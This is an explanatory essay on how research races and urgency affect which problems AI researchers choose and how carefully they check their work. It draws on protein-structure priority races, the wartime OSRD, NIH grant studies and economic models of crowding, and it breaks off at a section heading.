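# How Competition and Urgency Shape What AI Researchers Work On

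## What a research race is and how it could change research

In a research race, several parties pursue the same result, and the first to reach it gains much more than the second. Such races are old. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus, and Charles Darwin was distraught when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript very similar to his own unpublished work on evolution. Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also describe their work as a race against other companies or countries. Some of them describe it as a race to make the technology safe before it is too late.

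Researchers who believe they are racing may choose different problems from those who think they have time, and may check their results less. They may also work harder and on more important problems. Economists, historians and behavioural scientists have studied some of these possible effects, mostly outside AI.

### Races, perceived races and urgency

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, offers an unusually clear example of a race. There is one right answer to what shape a protein has, so two laboratories working on the same protein are seeking the same result, and only one can have priority, the credit for achieving or publishing a result first. Biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each one hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority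 in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used deposit and release dates to find teams that had independently deposited the same structure before a competitor's version became public. It found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

Scientists are "scooped" when a rival publishes first. In Hill and Stein's data, scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Publishing first therefore brings a reward, but the contest is far from winner-takes-all, since the losing paper still received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. The size of this gap matters because researchers would have no reason to race if first and second place brought the same rewards.

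A perceived race is one that researchers believe they are in, whether or not the rival is real or close. The best-known historical case is Los Alamos, where scientists set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was much further behind than they feared. Researchers can also race a particular rival without knowing it, as most of the losing teams in the Protein Data Bank did. They learned only near the end of their projects that they had lost.

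Researchers react to the risk they believe they face, and they may badly misjudge it. Hill and Stein gave 822 structural biologists a hypothetical case and asked how likely a team was to be scooped between submission and publication. The average guess was 27 percent, compared with 3 percent in the archive data. The biologists also expected a scooped paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, but the measured gap was 21 percent. Multiplying risk by loss gives an expected loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations using the biologists' estimates and about 0.6 percent using the archive data, a roughly twenty-five-fold difference. The hypothetical case does not match the archive exactly, but the biologists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein narrowed the data to the most similar projects.

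Urgency is the belief that a result will be worth much less, or that harm will follow, if it comes late. Researchers can feel it without having a rival. In a pandemic, a vaccine that arrives after the worst wave saves fewer people, even if only one laboratory in the world is working on it. One way to tell urgency from racing is to ask how a researcher would react to news that somebody else had succeeded. A scientist who only wants the pandemic to end would be relieved, while one who wants priority would be crushed. Most people probably feel some of both. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes both urgency and racing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in the next paragraph he warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives.

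### Who is racing whom

"The AI race" can refer to a race between states, companies, teams or individual researchers, and the prize differs with the level. For states, the usual prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that other states could no longer resist the one that holds it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work). It argues that a race must have a clearly defined goal, so countries are not in a GDP race just because they all want their economies to grow. It adds that losing becomes much less frightening if AI never confers a decisive advantage.

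Companies compete again for customers, investors and staff with every new model, so their contest looks more like a series of short races than a single race. Teams compete for credit for being first. Individual researchers have their careers at stake. Hill and Stein found that scientists who had lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer.

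These contests can intensify one another. The policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in comments for *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that an AI arms race can come from market competition, national security programmes or both. He also asked whether AI researchers had any incentive to show anything in their papers except advances in capability, which is a more ordinary academic pressure. But a race between companies or governments need not affect every researcher who works for them. An engineer at a company in fierce competition may spend years on a component that no rival cares about, while two doctoral students compete over a theorem with no commercial value. Evidence that governments or chief executives feel hurried is therefore weak evidence about what a particular researcher does day to day.

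In late 2026, people in AI speak of a race at several levels. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models of their time), describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The leading companies are close together. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and that Amodei called the delay substantial. His reason was that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Short timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a stated level) add to the pressure, and the employees write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.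 Statements like these are good evidence that people in AI perceive a race, but they don't show how it affects research.

### Four things that pressure can change

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) presents a model that helps separate the possible effects of a research race. In the model, a scientist sees how important a project would be if it succeeded and decides how much to invest in starting it. Once she has started, she decides how long to let the work mature. Each extra month improves the result but raises the risk that somebody else publishes first, so she stops when the extra quality is no longer worth the extra risk. More important projects offer greater rewards and attract more rivals, which raises the monthly risk and leads her to stop earlier. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their most hurried and lowest-quality work on the most important questions.

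Pressure can change a scientist's opening decision. A large prize or a frightening deadline may draw people into a field who would otherwise have done something else. Pressure can also change problem choice, the decision about which question to work on. In the Protein Data Bank, structures with high potential were 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be the object of a priority race than structures with low potential. That could be healthy, because important problems deserve more people. It becomes crowding when a problem attracts more researchers than the extra chance of solving it justifies, while other problems are neglected. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the latecomers gave up, as well as how many rivals there are.

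Pressure can also affect method choice, including how many approaches researchers try and how much checking they do. A team that expects to lose may drop a slow, original approach for one that somebody else has already shown to work. Hill and Stein's *Scooped!* reports something similar among the biologists who lost while their experiments were still in progress. They more often built on the winner's structure with a technique called molecular replacement, and they widened their papers to cover more structures and more of the protein's function. Followers in AI have the same option. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they are a few months behind and can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already tested.

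A race could also shorten the time a team spends checking its work before release. A biologist might publish a blurry structure in March instead of a sharp one in June, and an AI company might test a model for two weeks instead of ten. In AI, this effect worries people most. It is easy to confuse with the effect on methods, since a hurried team may run fewer checks and also release sooner. But a team with plenty of staff might run every check it had planned and still finish early.

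### The missing comparison

Suppose that a company tests a model for two weeks, releases it and then discovers a serious fault. The company may have tested for only two weeks because it was racing a rival, but a shortage of testers or a manager who thinks testing is a waste of money could have led to the same decision without a race. To know the race's effect, one has to know how long similar people would have tested a similar model under less pressure. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best a study can do is find a closely comparable group that faced less pressure.

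In protein research, Hill and Stein found that biologists finished structures of high potential more than two months faster than structures of low potential, and that the high-potential structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Racing could explain this, but important proteins may also be harder to solve, and difficulty alone could lower the quality. To separate the two explanations, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups. The US government pays scientists in these groups to deposit a wide variety of structures, and they care less about being first. Only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, against more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall with importance just as steeply in these groups as elsewhere, but it fell more steeply among the scientists who cared more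 about being first.

The comparison assumes that important proteins were harder to the same degree for both kinds of scientist. Hill and Stein added a survey experiment that does not need this assumption. They randomly varied how competitive a project appeared, and researchers who believed that they had strong competition chose to work faster and run fewer quality checks. The experiment is weaker evidence about behaviour, because respondents were answering a survey rather than committing three months to laboratory work, but random assignment makes it stronger evidence about cause. The respondents also came from several sciences, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to protein research.

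Frontier AI has no obvious counterpart to the structural genomics groups. University researchers face less commercial pressure, but they have far less computing power, so they could not take on many of the same problems. Comparing one company before and after a rival's launch is also difficult, because the company's budget, staff and models all change over the same months.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory game in which 172 pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and, on weaker evidence, when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses,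 conducted after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. Every pair raced under the same rules, and no group played without a rival, so the experiment can show what influences people within a race but not how much of their risk-taking came from having a rival.

### Three views and the questions between them

One view is that urgency directs research well, because a deadline or a rival pulls able people away from idle questions and towards the ones that matter. A second is that racing distorts research by drawing people to quick, crowded problems and making them careless. A third is that money, computing power and fashion determine most of what researchers do, so their work would be much the same without rivalry. More than one of these views can be right, since urgency could lead researchers to choose a better problem and also to check their work less carefully in the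 same project.

- Does urgency move people to better problems? Ryan Hill, in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped*, gives the economist's reason for liking competition, which is that it can encourage effort and early disclosure. More effort is a clear gain only if it goes to problems that needed it.

- Does rivalry reduce care? Bostrom's argument, as *Superintelligence 28* summarises it, is that when several projects are close and the first will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. The guide adds a sensible limit: the winner has to live with the result too, so one should often expect less safety than everybody would like and not none at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but claims that competition can also raise standards. When recruits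 tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he writes, those companies become interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm, though the mechanism is plausible.

- Do people stop when the reason for hurry is gone? If fear of a rival is what keeps a project going, the end of the rival should end the project or at least slow it. If careers, budgets and curiosity keep it going, little will change. Work at Los Alamos continued after Germany surrendered, which is why historians' accounts of that laboratory matter here.

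- Is the rival real? *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the US–China race largely a fiction, on the ground that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and places the real race among mostly American companies. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. That is a measure of distance and cannot show intent; a country may keep pace without trying to overtake. Nor is the answer fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans go on saying that it is.

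## The view that urgency turns research to the right problems

People who defend races in research usually concede that races are unpleasant. They argue that scientists left to themselves tend to study what they already know how to study, and that a prize or a deadline can pull them towards problems that other people need solved. This argument is older than AI, and its most careful version comes from scholars who asked why science gives so much credit to whoever is first.

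### Why science rewards the first finder

In a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why scientists had fought for centuries over who discovered something first. He argued that science values original contributions but has little to reward them with except recognition. A scientist can't charge others for using a law of nature. Once she publishes it, it belongs to everybody, and she keeps only the credit for finding it. Bad temper could not explain all the disputes, because they involved modest people who rarely quarrelled about anything else, and sometimes friends with nothing to gain fought on a scientist's behalf. Merton also saw that the desire for credit could tempt people into fraud and false charges of plagiarism.

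This explains why scientists care about being first, but not why the runner-up should get so little. Somebody who makes the same discovery a week later has worked just as hard and may be just as talented. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) looked for the answer in the rule's benefits to everybody else. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to distribute resources among research programmes, and asks which system benefits society most.

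An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Four laboratories want to make a vaccine, and each can try approach A or approach B. A is more promising, but each extra laboratory on the same approach adds less to its chance of success than the one before. The two approaches succeed or fail independently.

| Laboratories on A and B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance of at least one vaccine |
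|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 35% | 84% |
| 2 and 2 | 60% | 52% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| 0 and 4 | 0% | 65% | 65% |

The chance of a vaccine is highest, at 84 percent, with three laboratories on A and one on B. But nobody assigns the laboratories, and each goes where it expects the most credit. Suppose every approach that succeeds earns 100 points, early or late, and the laboratories working on it share the points equally. With three laboratories on A, each expects 25 points (a 75 percent chance of 100 points, divided by three). If one of them moves to B, it expects 26. So one moves, leaving two laboratories on each approach, and the chance of a vaccine falls to 81 percent.

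Now suppose that only the first approach to succeed earns the 100 points, and that if both succeed, each is equally likely to be first. A laboratory that moves from A to B leaves two behind on A, which succeed 60 percent of the time. In half of those cases A would beat B, so B's expected prize shrinks by 30 percent and the laboratory can expect only 18 points. It stays on A, where it expects almost 21, because the lone laboratory on B is a much weaker rival. The laboratory on B also stays, since it expects 22 points there and would get 20 as the fourth on A. The priority rule therefore produces the best split, with three laboratories on A and one on B, without anyone planning it.

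In this example, a second vaccine saves nobody the first would not have saved. A system that rewards it anyway draws laboratories to the weaker approach for successes that are often redundant. The priority rule does not reward those redundant successes, but some laboratories still choose the weaker approach because a fourth share of the crowded one is worth so little.

The argument depends on several assumptions, most importantly that later successes add almost nothing. Strevens claims that the rule is especially well suited to such cases. With real vaccines, a second success can be valuable because the first may have side effects or be hard to manufacture. In many sciences, a second team reaching the same result also gives people a reason to believe the first.

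The laboratories must also judge the odds correctly. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study greatly overestimated the risk of being scooped, and a mistake like that can ruin the arrangement. If the lone laboratory on B believed that its rivals had a 95 percent chance instead of 75, it would expect 18 points from staying and at least 24 from joining them. All four laboratories would then work on A, and the chance of a vaccine would drop to 80 percent.

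A smaller limitation of the example is that it gives the runner-up no credit, while the losers of real races, like those in the Protein Data Bank, still get much of it. Giving the runner-up 40 of the 100 points wouldn't change any laboratory's expected reward, because the second success would still add nothing to the total and each side is equally likely to come first when both succeed. The example also leaves out things that matter a great deal in practice. Its laboratories can't get ahead by skipping checks, and they can move freely between A and B.

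### Effort and early disclosure

Rivalry may also make people work harder. In *Innovation*, a survey of the economics of the subject, Bryan and Williams (2021) explain a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Research is uncertain, and outsiders can't see how hard a researcher is trying. Paying her the same whether or not she succeeds gives her a reason to shirk, but paying her only for success makes her carry a risk that may have little to do with her effort.

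A contest eases the problem because when several teams attempt the same task, whoever pays them doesn't need to know how hard it was. The order in which they finish gives some information about their effort and skill, and bad luck that affects all the teams cancels out. Economists call this a tournament, after the model of pay by rank that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981. In science, contests also speed disclosure, because a scientist normally has to publish to claim priority and may lose it by waiting.

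The point about disclosure doesn't apply well to AI companies. A company can win customers with a method it never publishes, so competition gives it a reason to keep the method secret. The point about effort applies better, because a company's managers face the same difficulty Arrow described and can compare their product with a rival's.

Bryan and Williams give two reasons why firms may do more research than society needs. First, an inventor who enters a race ignores that she lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Second, a product that is only slightly better than its rivals can take nearly the whole market. The maker of a slightly improved heart drug, for example, might earn a fortune even though patients benefit only a little.

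But they also report that society's return on research far exceeds the return to those who pay for it, even after allowing for racing and for sales that one firm takes from another. One calculation they cite, by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, starts by assuming that all economic growth comes from domestic research. It gives a social return of up to 67 percent, and at least 20 percent after corrections for factors such as the time new ideas take to spread. Another, by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, puts social returns at at least twice private ones. A defender of competition can reasonably conclude that the world has too little research and should welcome whatever produces more. But these figures are for research in general, so they don't show whether a fifth laboratory working on the same protein, or a fifth company training nearly the same model, adds much.

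### The wartime research office

The Second World War is the best-documented case of an emergency redirecting research. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and several colleagues persuaded President Roosevelt to fund a committee for military research, which a year later grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Until then, the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture, and many academics were wary of public money. By 1945 OSRD had placed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) assembled the records of these contracts and of 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD funded. At the height of the war, the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

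The work differed sharply from what inventors had been doing before. Radar accounted for 0.2 percent of American patents between 1933 and 1940, and for 6.6 percent of OSRD's. The shares for nuclear energy were 0.1 and 4.0 percent. OSRD's first condition for any project was that it would help to win the war, so it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which were a weapon for a later war. Its secretary, Irvin Stewart, wrote afterwards that the "shift in emphasis and even in direction was enormous". OSRD also took on projects that were unlikely to succeed. Some failed, including synthetic penicillin. Los Alamos, which grew out of early OSRD research on fission, guarded against failure by developing more than one bomb design at a time.

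Gross and Sampat examined whether any of this outlasted the war. They grouped American patents into clusters by county and area of technology. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, and they tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with large and small OSRD shares followed parallel trends until 1940 and diverged afterward, which suggests that OSRD hadn't simply picked places that were already taking off. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

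Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main radar laboratory, is the extreme case. Its communications patents grew almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level when it ended, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times that level. New firms appeared, others moved in, and private patenting rose along with public patenting. Wartime inventors continuing their own work were not the main source of this later growth.

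These estimates could be too high if OSRD chose technologies that were about to boom anyway. Gross and Sampat answer that its officials cared about immediate military use and gave little thought to civilian demand. That is plausible, though the officials also considered technical feasibility, and feasible technologies are more likely to boom. Clusters also compete for the same engineers, so one county's gain may partly be another's loss. The estimates are therefore a better measure of the widening gap between places than of the country's gain. But American patenting also rose sharply relative to foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests that the country as a whole gained something.

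Urgency's share of the effect is harder to determine, because OSRD combined a deadline, an enormous budget and central direction, and no group of counties received the money without the war. Patent counts also can't show whether electronics was a better use of the country's physicists than the work they had put aside, though the value of radar and mass-produced penicillin to the Allies is a strong argument for the wartime choice of problems. And OSRD did not rely on the mechanism in Strevens's argument, in which rival scientists sort themselves by chasing priority. Its officials chose the problems together with the armed forces and then looked for people who could solve them quickly. The wartime record therefore supports the belief that urgency under central direction can turn research to important problems, but it provides much less evidence about urgency among competitors whom nobody coordinates.

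Senator Harley Kilgore believed at the time that OSRD had slowed the development of technology by concentrating its contracts in big companies and a few universities. Bush's admirers, on the other hand, may overrate OSRD. Gross and Sampat argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that parts of its approach are still useful in a crisis, but warn against generalising too freely from that war.

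### The argument in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form for AI in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected automated research to then lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that the first state to have superintelligence would hold a decisive military advantage.

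Much of Aschenbrenner's essay concerns what people ought to work on, though it is often read as a call to go faster. He thought AI companies were careless about spies and should make their models and methods far harder to steal. He wanted much more work on how people could control systems smarter than themselves. He also expected the American government to end up running a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. He thought the race and the safety work supported each other, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety. A two-year lead would let it slow down at the dangerous moment, which it would hardly dare to do with a lead of two months.

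Aschenbrenner's reasoning is therefore persuasive if hurrying now produces a large lead later, but much weaker if rivals keep up. Amodei estimates that leads in 2026 are a matter of months. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is the kind of use Aschenbrenner had in mind for a lead, and the company measured the delay in weeks.

Inside companies, the appeal to urgency is more practical. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to the staff who build the company's Gemini models, *The New York Times* reported. He told them that "the final race to A.G.I. [artificial general intelligence] is afoot" and called sixty hours a week the sweet spot of productivity. He also urged them to use Google's own AI more when writing code, because he expected general intelligence to come from AI that improves itself. His case for longer hours is a plain version of the tournament argument,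 since it gives a rival as the reason to work more. His request about coding concerns method, but it also marks coding as a problem that deserves special attention. The memo is good evidence of how a founder wanted to use the race, but it doesn't show that anybody changed what they were working on.

Some developers who fear the race give a different reason for taking part in it. Anthropic's version, in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), runs roughly as follows. Somebody will probably build very powerful AI whatever any single company does. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so studying those dangers requires access to those models. Training them is expensive, so a developer worried about safety needs investors and customers, and has to keep up with its rivals to attract them. A leading company can also influence what other companies and governments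 consider normal. Amodei's claim that recruits bring Anthropic's practices to its competitors' attention is an example of this influence.

The argument is about problem choice as much as influence. If it is right, safety researchers have to work at the frontier, and so take part in the competition, to study the right systems. Its weakest premise is that the company's participation has little effect on how fast everybody else moves. A new competitor that trains excellent models gives the others a reason to hurry, and safety work on those models may never make up for that. The argument is also uncomfortably flexible, since a company could use it to defend almost any release that kept it near the front. Testing it would require knowing how fast the others would have gone without that company, which nobody has observed.

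Some safety research, such as testing what the newest models can do, plainly needs access to those models. Other work, such as the mathematics of why learning systems generalise, may not need it at all. The need for access therefore justifies having some safety researchers at the frontier, but it doesn't settle how many.

### Researchers do not move easily

All these arguments depend on researchers changing direction when the reward or the danger is large enough. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured how large a reward it takes. He used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also holds grant competitions on topics it chooses, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.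 Each competition usually offers $2 million to $3 million in total.

Scientists deciding whether to enter a funding competition weigh the money on offer against their familiarity with the topic. Myers knew how much each competition offered, how closely its topic resembled each scientist's earlier publications, and who applied. When scientists passed over a large sum for an unfamiliar topic and applied for a smaller one closer to their own work, he could infer how much money it would take to make them switch. In a summary for general readers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that getting a scientist to change their research by 30 percent takes about $4 million in expected funding. Changes of that size are common in his data, but the sum is much larger than any of the NIH's usual grants. An earlier draft of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's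 *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in practice, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a topic's similarity to a scientist's past work affected the chance of applying far more than money did, though more money also attracted applicants. A topic in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of one at the 80th percentile.

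Myers also asked whether winning changed the research that scientists did. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a grant of that size apparently redirects scientists only temporarily.

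Scientists who do move also tend to produce less influential work. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who studied the protein races, worked with Yian Yin, Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones on *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), which measures how far each of millions of papers and patents lay from its authors' previous work. For papers, the measure compares the journals an author cites in the new paper with those she cited before, so a biologist who suddenly cites only economics journals has made a very large pivot. About 7 percent of the papers closest to their authors' previous work ranked among the top 5 percent of their field by citations, compared with only about 2 percent of the papers farthest from it.

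The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. Part of it could come from who pivots, since scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to leave their area. Hill and his colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into a new one, including the Covid-19 pandemic, and found a substantial penalty there too. This is a problem for the view that urgency directs research well, because in an emergency many researchers quickly move far from their earlier work.

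Supporters of this view reply that a large enough emergency justifies this loss. If the chance of an outstanding paper falls from 7 percent to 2 when a researcher switches problems, the new problem has to be about three and a half times as important as the old one to compensate. Few ordinary changes of fashion would meet that threshold, but a pandemic or a world war easily would. Citations are also a poor measure of what an emergency needs, because a competent but unoriginal drug trial may save many lives and still get few citations.

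The money that Myers describes pays for research as well as for persuading people. On his figure, $4 billion, less than half of what OSRD spent, would be enough to move a thousand scientists by 30 percent. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of the research. Similarly, academic physicists led most of OSRD's major programmes, even though much of the work was engineering that few Americans had ever done.

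Myers also measured the price of changing subjects in peacetime. A scientist who would want millions of dollars to switch in an ordinary year might do it for her normal salary if she believed her country was in danger. AI companies and safety organisations both rely on urgency in this way when they recruit. But a mistaken belief persuades people just as well, so they may accept all the losses of changing subjects for an emergency that is smaller or further off than they think.

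Switching topics may be easier in AI than in biomedicine. Many AI researchers use the same software and similar kinds of model, so someone who has worked on image recognition can move to language models without starting again. Moving from training models to the theory of how to control them is a bigger change, and the figures from biomedicine may be a better guide to how hard it is.

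## The view that racing draws researchers to quick and crowded problems

Critics of research races object that much of the work goes to the wrong problems, though they usually accept that rivals work hard. A researcher who wants to be first looks for the problem that offers her the most for her time, even if somebody else would have solved it anyway. Economists have built several models of this objection, some in which too many people chase the most valuable problem and others in which people leave it for an easier one.

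### Two researchers and two problems

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) begins with two researchers and two unsolved problems. Solving the rich problem is worth zH and solving the poor one zL, to both the researcher and society. A researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability p. Two researchers on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is higher than p but less than twice as high, because they sometimes duplicate each other's work. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has an expected payoff of half of q times the problem's value.

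Somebody who could assign the researchers would get q × zH by sending both to the rich problem and p × (zH + zL) by splitting them up. Both should therefore take the rich problem only if

(q − p) × zH ≥ p × zL.

The left side is what a second researcher adds to the rich problem, and the right side is what she would add on the poor one. A researcher choosing for herself compares different amounts. She expects half of q × zH if she joins her rival, so both take the rich problem once

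(q × zH) / 2 ≥ p × zL.

Suppose a researcher working alone solves a problem with probability p = 0.5, two working on the same problem solve it with probability q = 0.75, and the rich problem is worth 1.5 and the poor one 1. The total expected value is 1.25 if the two researchers split up and 1.125 if both work on the rich problem. But if a researcher's rival is already on the rich problem, she expects about 0.56 from joining him and only 0.5 from working on the poor one, so both choose the rich problem. Only 0.375 of her 0.56 is new value. The rest is her rival's loss, since his expected reward falls from 0.75 to 0.56 when she joins.

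With these probabilities, both researchers should work on the rich problem only if it is worth at least twice as much as the poor one. Rivals will both choose it once it is worth a third more than the poor one. When it is worth more than twice as much, they are right to do so.

Strevens's defence of the priority rule, which this result seems to contradict, concerns laboratories that all pursue the same goal. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead model separate problems, each worth solving whether or not anyone solves the others.

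Their full model has many problems and a fixed number of researchers, so each researcher added to a crowded problem is taken from another. Under standard assumptions about how discoveries arrive, too many researchers work on the problems with the highest returns. The loss is moderate if researchers never change problems. In an illustrative calculation, the best allocation produces at most about 20 percent more than the allocation that results from competition.

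### Good problems solved too soon

Losses can be much larger when researchers move on after each discovery, partly because they can still work on an unsolved problem later. In another of Hopenhayn and Squintani's examples, the rich problem is worth 3 and the poor one 1. One researcher working on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two solve it with probability 1/2. With only one round of research, crowding and splitting up both yield 1.5 on average. With a second round, in which both researchers can work on whatever remains, splitting up yields about 2.55 in total and crowding yields 2.5.

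Splitting up does better because it more often leaves the rich problem open for the second round, when the researchers can work on it together. But because nobody owns an unsolved problem, a researcher who leaves the rich one alone at first must share the later benefit with her rival. She expects 1.25 from crowding in and about 0.90 from starting with the poor problem, so she crowds in.

The other reason is the cost of changing problems. When one researcher solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to start again on another, and the winner does not bear that cost. Suppose that moving a researcher costs 1 and that the least valuable problem anyone works on is worth 2. In the model, a problem worth 10 then attracts eight researchers. Moving all eight after it is solved costs 8, so the crowding cancels the better problem's whole advantage and leaves society with a net gain of 2, the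 same as from the least valuable problem.

Hopenhayn and Squintani ran the model with a range of values based on estimates of what patents are worth. With a moving cost of 1 million, competition produced about 28 percent of the value of the best allocation. As the cost approached zero, the share fell to 17 percent.

Surprisingly, the loss grows as moving gets cheaper, but vanishes if moving is completely free. This is because cheaper moves attract such large crowds that the total cost of moving stays the same. In this version of the model, rivals also solve problems of the same total value as a planner would, and the whole loss comes from moving people around. The calculation is therefore not evidence that competition leaves the world with worse discoveries. It also assumes that new problems turn up regardless of which old ones people solve. In practice, solving one problem often reveals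 another worth solving, and Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that this would reduce the loss.

Patents don't correct the pull toward quick and crowded problems, because they give people rights over solutions and the pull comes from a lack of rights over problems. Subsidies for less fashionable work could help. Academic prizes and careers might strengthen the pull if they lead researchers to compete for a few famous breakthroughs.

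### Leaving a valuable problem for an easy one

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) describes a different mistake, in which firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries. *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020), an early paper on the Covid-19 pandemic, gives the simplest illustration. Invention A takes a year to make, while invention B can be made immediately. Once somebody has made either one, the other is worth nothing.

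Suppose A is worth 100, or 90 after allowing for the wait, and B is worth 25. Society does best if everyone works on A. If three companies do, each has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects 30, so none gains by switching to B. If a fourth company joins them, each expects only 22.5, and any of them can do better by making B at once. Society then gets 25 instead of 90, because the company that makes B ignores that doing so makes everyone else's work on A worthless.

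The problem grows with the number of rivals, which matters in emergencies. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) extends the example to discoveries that arrive at uncertain times and second inventions that keep some of their value. When every invention in a field becomes more valuable, more companies enter. With many companies at work, even a difficult project should finish fairly soon, so a planner would put them all on the valuable one. But each company now has less chance of winning anything after the first discovery, so it has more reason to pursue a quick one. Urgency can therefore increase the total amount of research while worsening the choice of problems.

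Bryan and Lemus also found that firms may be pulled in the opposite direction, toward inventions that are too difficult, if they can keep more of the value. An easy discovery that everybody else can build on may be worth a great deal to society but very little to the firm that makes it. This makes the market harder to correct, because an official would have to know about the inventions that nobody made to set the rewards correctly. In an earlier abstract of the paper, posted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus conclude that patents and prizes may even do more harm than having no policy.

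Whether valuable work or easy work attracts too many people depends on a few assumptions. In both models, researchers go where they expect the highest reward for each month of work. A problem can offer that because its answer is valuable or easy to find, and Hopenhayn and Squintani call both kinds "hot". In their model, too many people also choose the easier of two equally valuable problems.

The models differ in what harm this behaviour does. In Bryan and Lemus's model, doubling the number of researchers on a problem doubles the speed of work, and researchers can switch projects without loss. The best plan is then to put everybody on the best problem and move them all to the next one afterwards, so crowding on a valuable problem wastes nothing. The harm comes from quick inventions that take away the market for slower, better ones. Hopenhayn and Squintani's basic model has no such harm, since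 solving one problem leaves the value of the others unchanged. Its losses come from duplicating work, moving researchers between problems, and failing to save good problems for later. A real field could easily suffer from the harms in both models.

### Hidden failures and work for the future

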